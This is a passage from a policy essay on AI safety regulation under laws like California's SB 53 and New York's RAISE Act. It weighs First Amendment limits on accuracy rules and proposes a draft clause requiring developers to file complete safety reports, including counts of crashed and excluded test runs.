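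Another worry is that penalties for false statements will make developers say less. Participants in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the penalty gives companies a further reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. One participant replied that the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also forces developers to give enough detail. That is right, so lawmakers shouldn't adopt the penalty without such a requirement. For example, if developers have to report the number of crashed runs, they can't write "tested extensively" instead.

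Requiring developers to disclose information raises a First Amendment problem. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. Under these cases, requiring a developer to report how many test runs crashed seems easier to defend than requiring its opinion on how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

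Punishing false statements raises a separate constitutional question. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the justices in the majority distinguished it from laws against lying to government officials. A strict accuracy rule is therefore legally safer if it covers factual reports to a regulator but not public debate. Courts have not yet settled how to treat AI safety reports.

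The most practical objection is that someone has to judge what is material. The NRC's test is based on a reasonable reviewer, and its reviewers are engineers who have read many similar submissions. California sends its reports to an emergency services office and leaves enforcement to lawyers. New York's plan is better because its dedicated office can charge large developers for its costs, much as the NRC recovers most of its budget through fees. But the office is part of the state's financial regulator and will have to compete with AI companies for staff.

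According to Hatz, several researchers stress that a regulator needs deep technical expertise. Some suggest that private auditors check governance and security while a public body evaluates the most safety-critical features of models. That would be a sensible use of scarce staff, because people who run such tests will quickly learn which omissions matter.

### A draft clause

A legislature could add the following to a law like SB 53 or RAISE. "Safety filing" means a document on severe risks that the law requires a developer to send to the regulator.

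1. A large developer must ensure that its safety filings and required test records are complete and accurate in all material respects.
2. For each test that a safety filing relies on, the developer must report how many runs it started, how many failed for technical reasons and how many it excluded. It must keep the logs for five years.
3. The developer must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning facts that would lead a reasonable developer to believe that a model poses a significant danger to the public, or that a safety filing is materially wrong.
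4. No employee or contractor may give the regulator, the developer or another contractor information for a filing or required record that the person knows to be materially inaccurate or incomplete. An officer who approves a filing is also liable for recklessness about its accuracy.
5. An opinion does not breach this section if the developer sincerely holds it, competent work supports it, and the filing states the main facts behind it.
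6. The regulator may not penalise a developer for an honest error that the developer promptly finds and corrects before the regulator has relied on the information or questioned it.
7. After a hearing, the regulator may bar a person who breaches paragraph 4 from preparing or approving safety filings for up to five years.
8. Information is material if a reasonable technical reviewer should consider it when assessing a model's risks.

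The company's duty applies regardless of fault, but only to filings and required records. Public statements would stay under the existing bans, with their good-faith exception. This arrangement gives the regulator reliable information without making developers strictly liable for every interview or blog post, and it should be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

The run counts would have exposed the problem in the example, because any reader told of the 40 technical failures could have recalculated the success rate. Five years is both SB 53's retention period for unredacted documents and the usual federal deadline for seeking civil fines.

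The duty to notify uses an objective test so that a developer can't delay the deadline by not discussing a bad result. But cautious developers will report some things that turn out not to matter. The regulator could reduce these unnecessary reports by publishing examples. Ortega, one of the researchers Hatz reviewed, similarly suggests that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents.

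Evaluators and contractors are liable only for what they know, so that they have less to fear from admitting a mistake. Officers face a stricter standard because they can decide how much their staff tell them. The manager who avoided the log would be liable under this clause whether or not avoiding knowledge counts as knowing. Some officers will respond by keeping records to protect themselves, so a regulator should apply the stricter standard only to the few people who approve filings.

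The opinion exception follows North Anna but adds a duty to state the underlying facts, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether the work was competent. Credit for correcting an error is guaranteed rather than discretionary, because a developer deciding whether to admit one needs to know the result in advance. The credit covers only honest errors by the company and doesn't protect a person who lied.

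The ban needs no licensing system because the regulator can reject a filing that a barred person prepared or approved. The definition of "material" keeps the NRC's focus on what a reviewer should consider. A new regulator won't have decades of decisions to draw on, so it should publish a list of facts it will always treat as material, starting with failed and excluded test runs.
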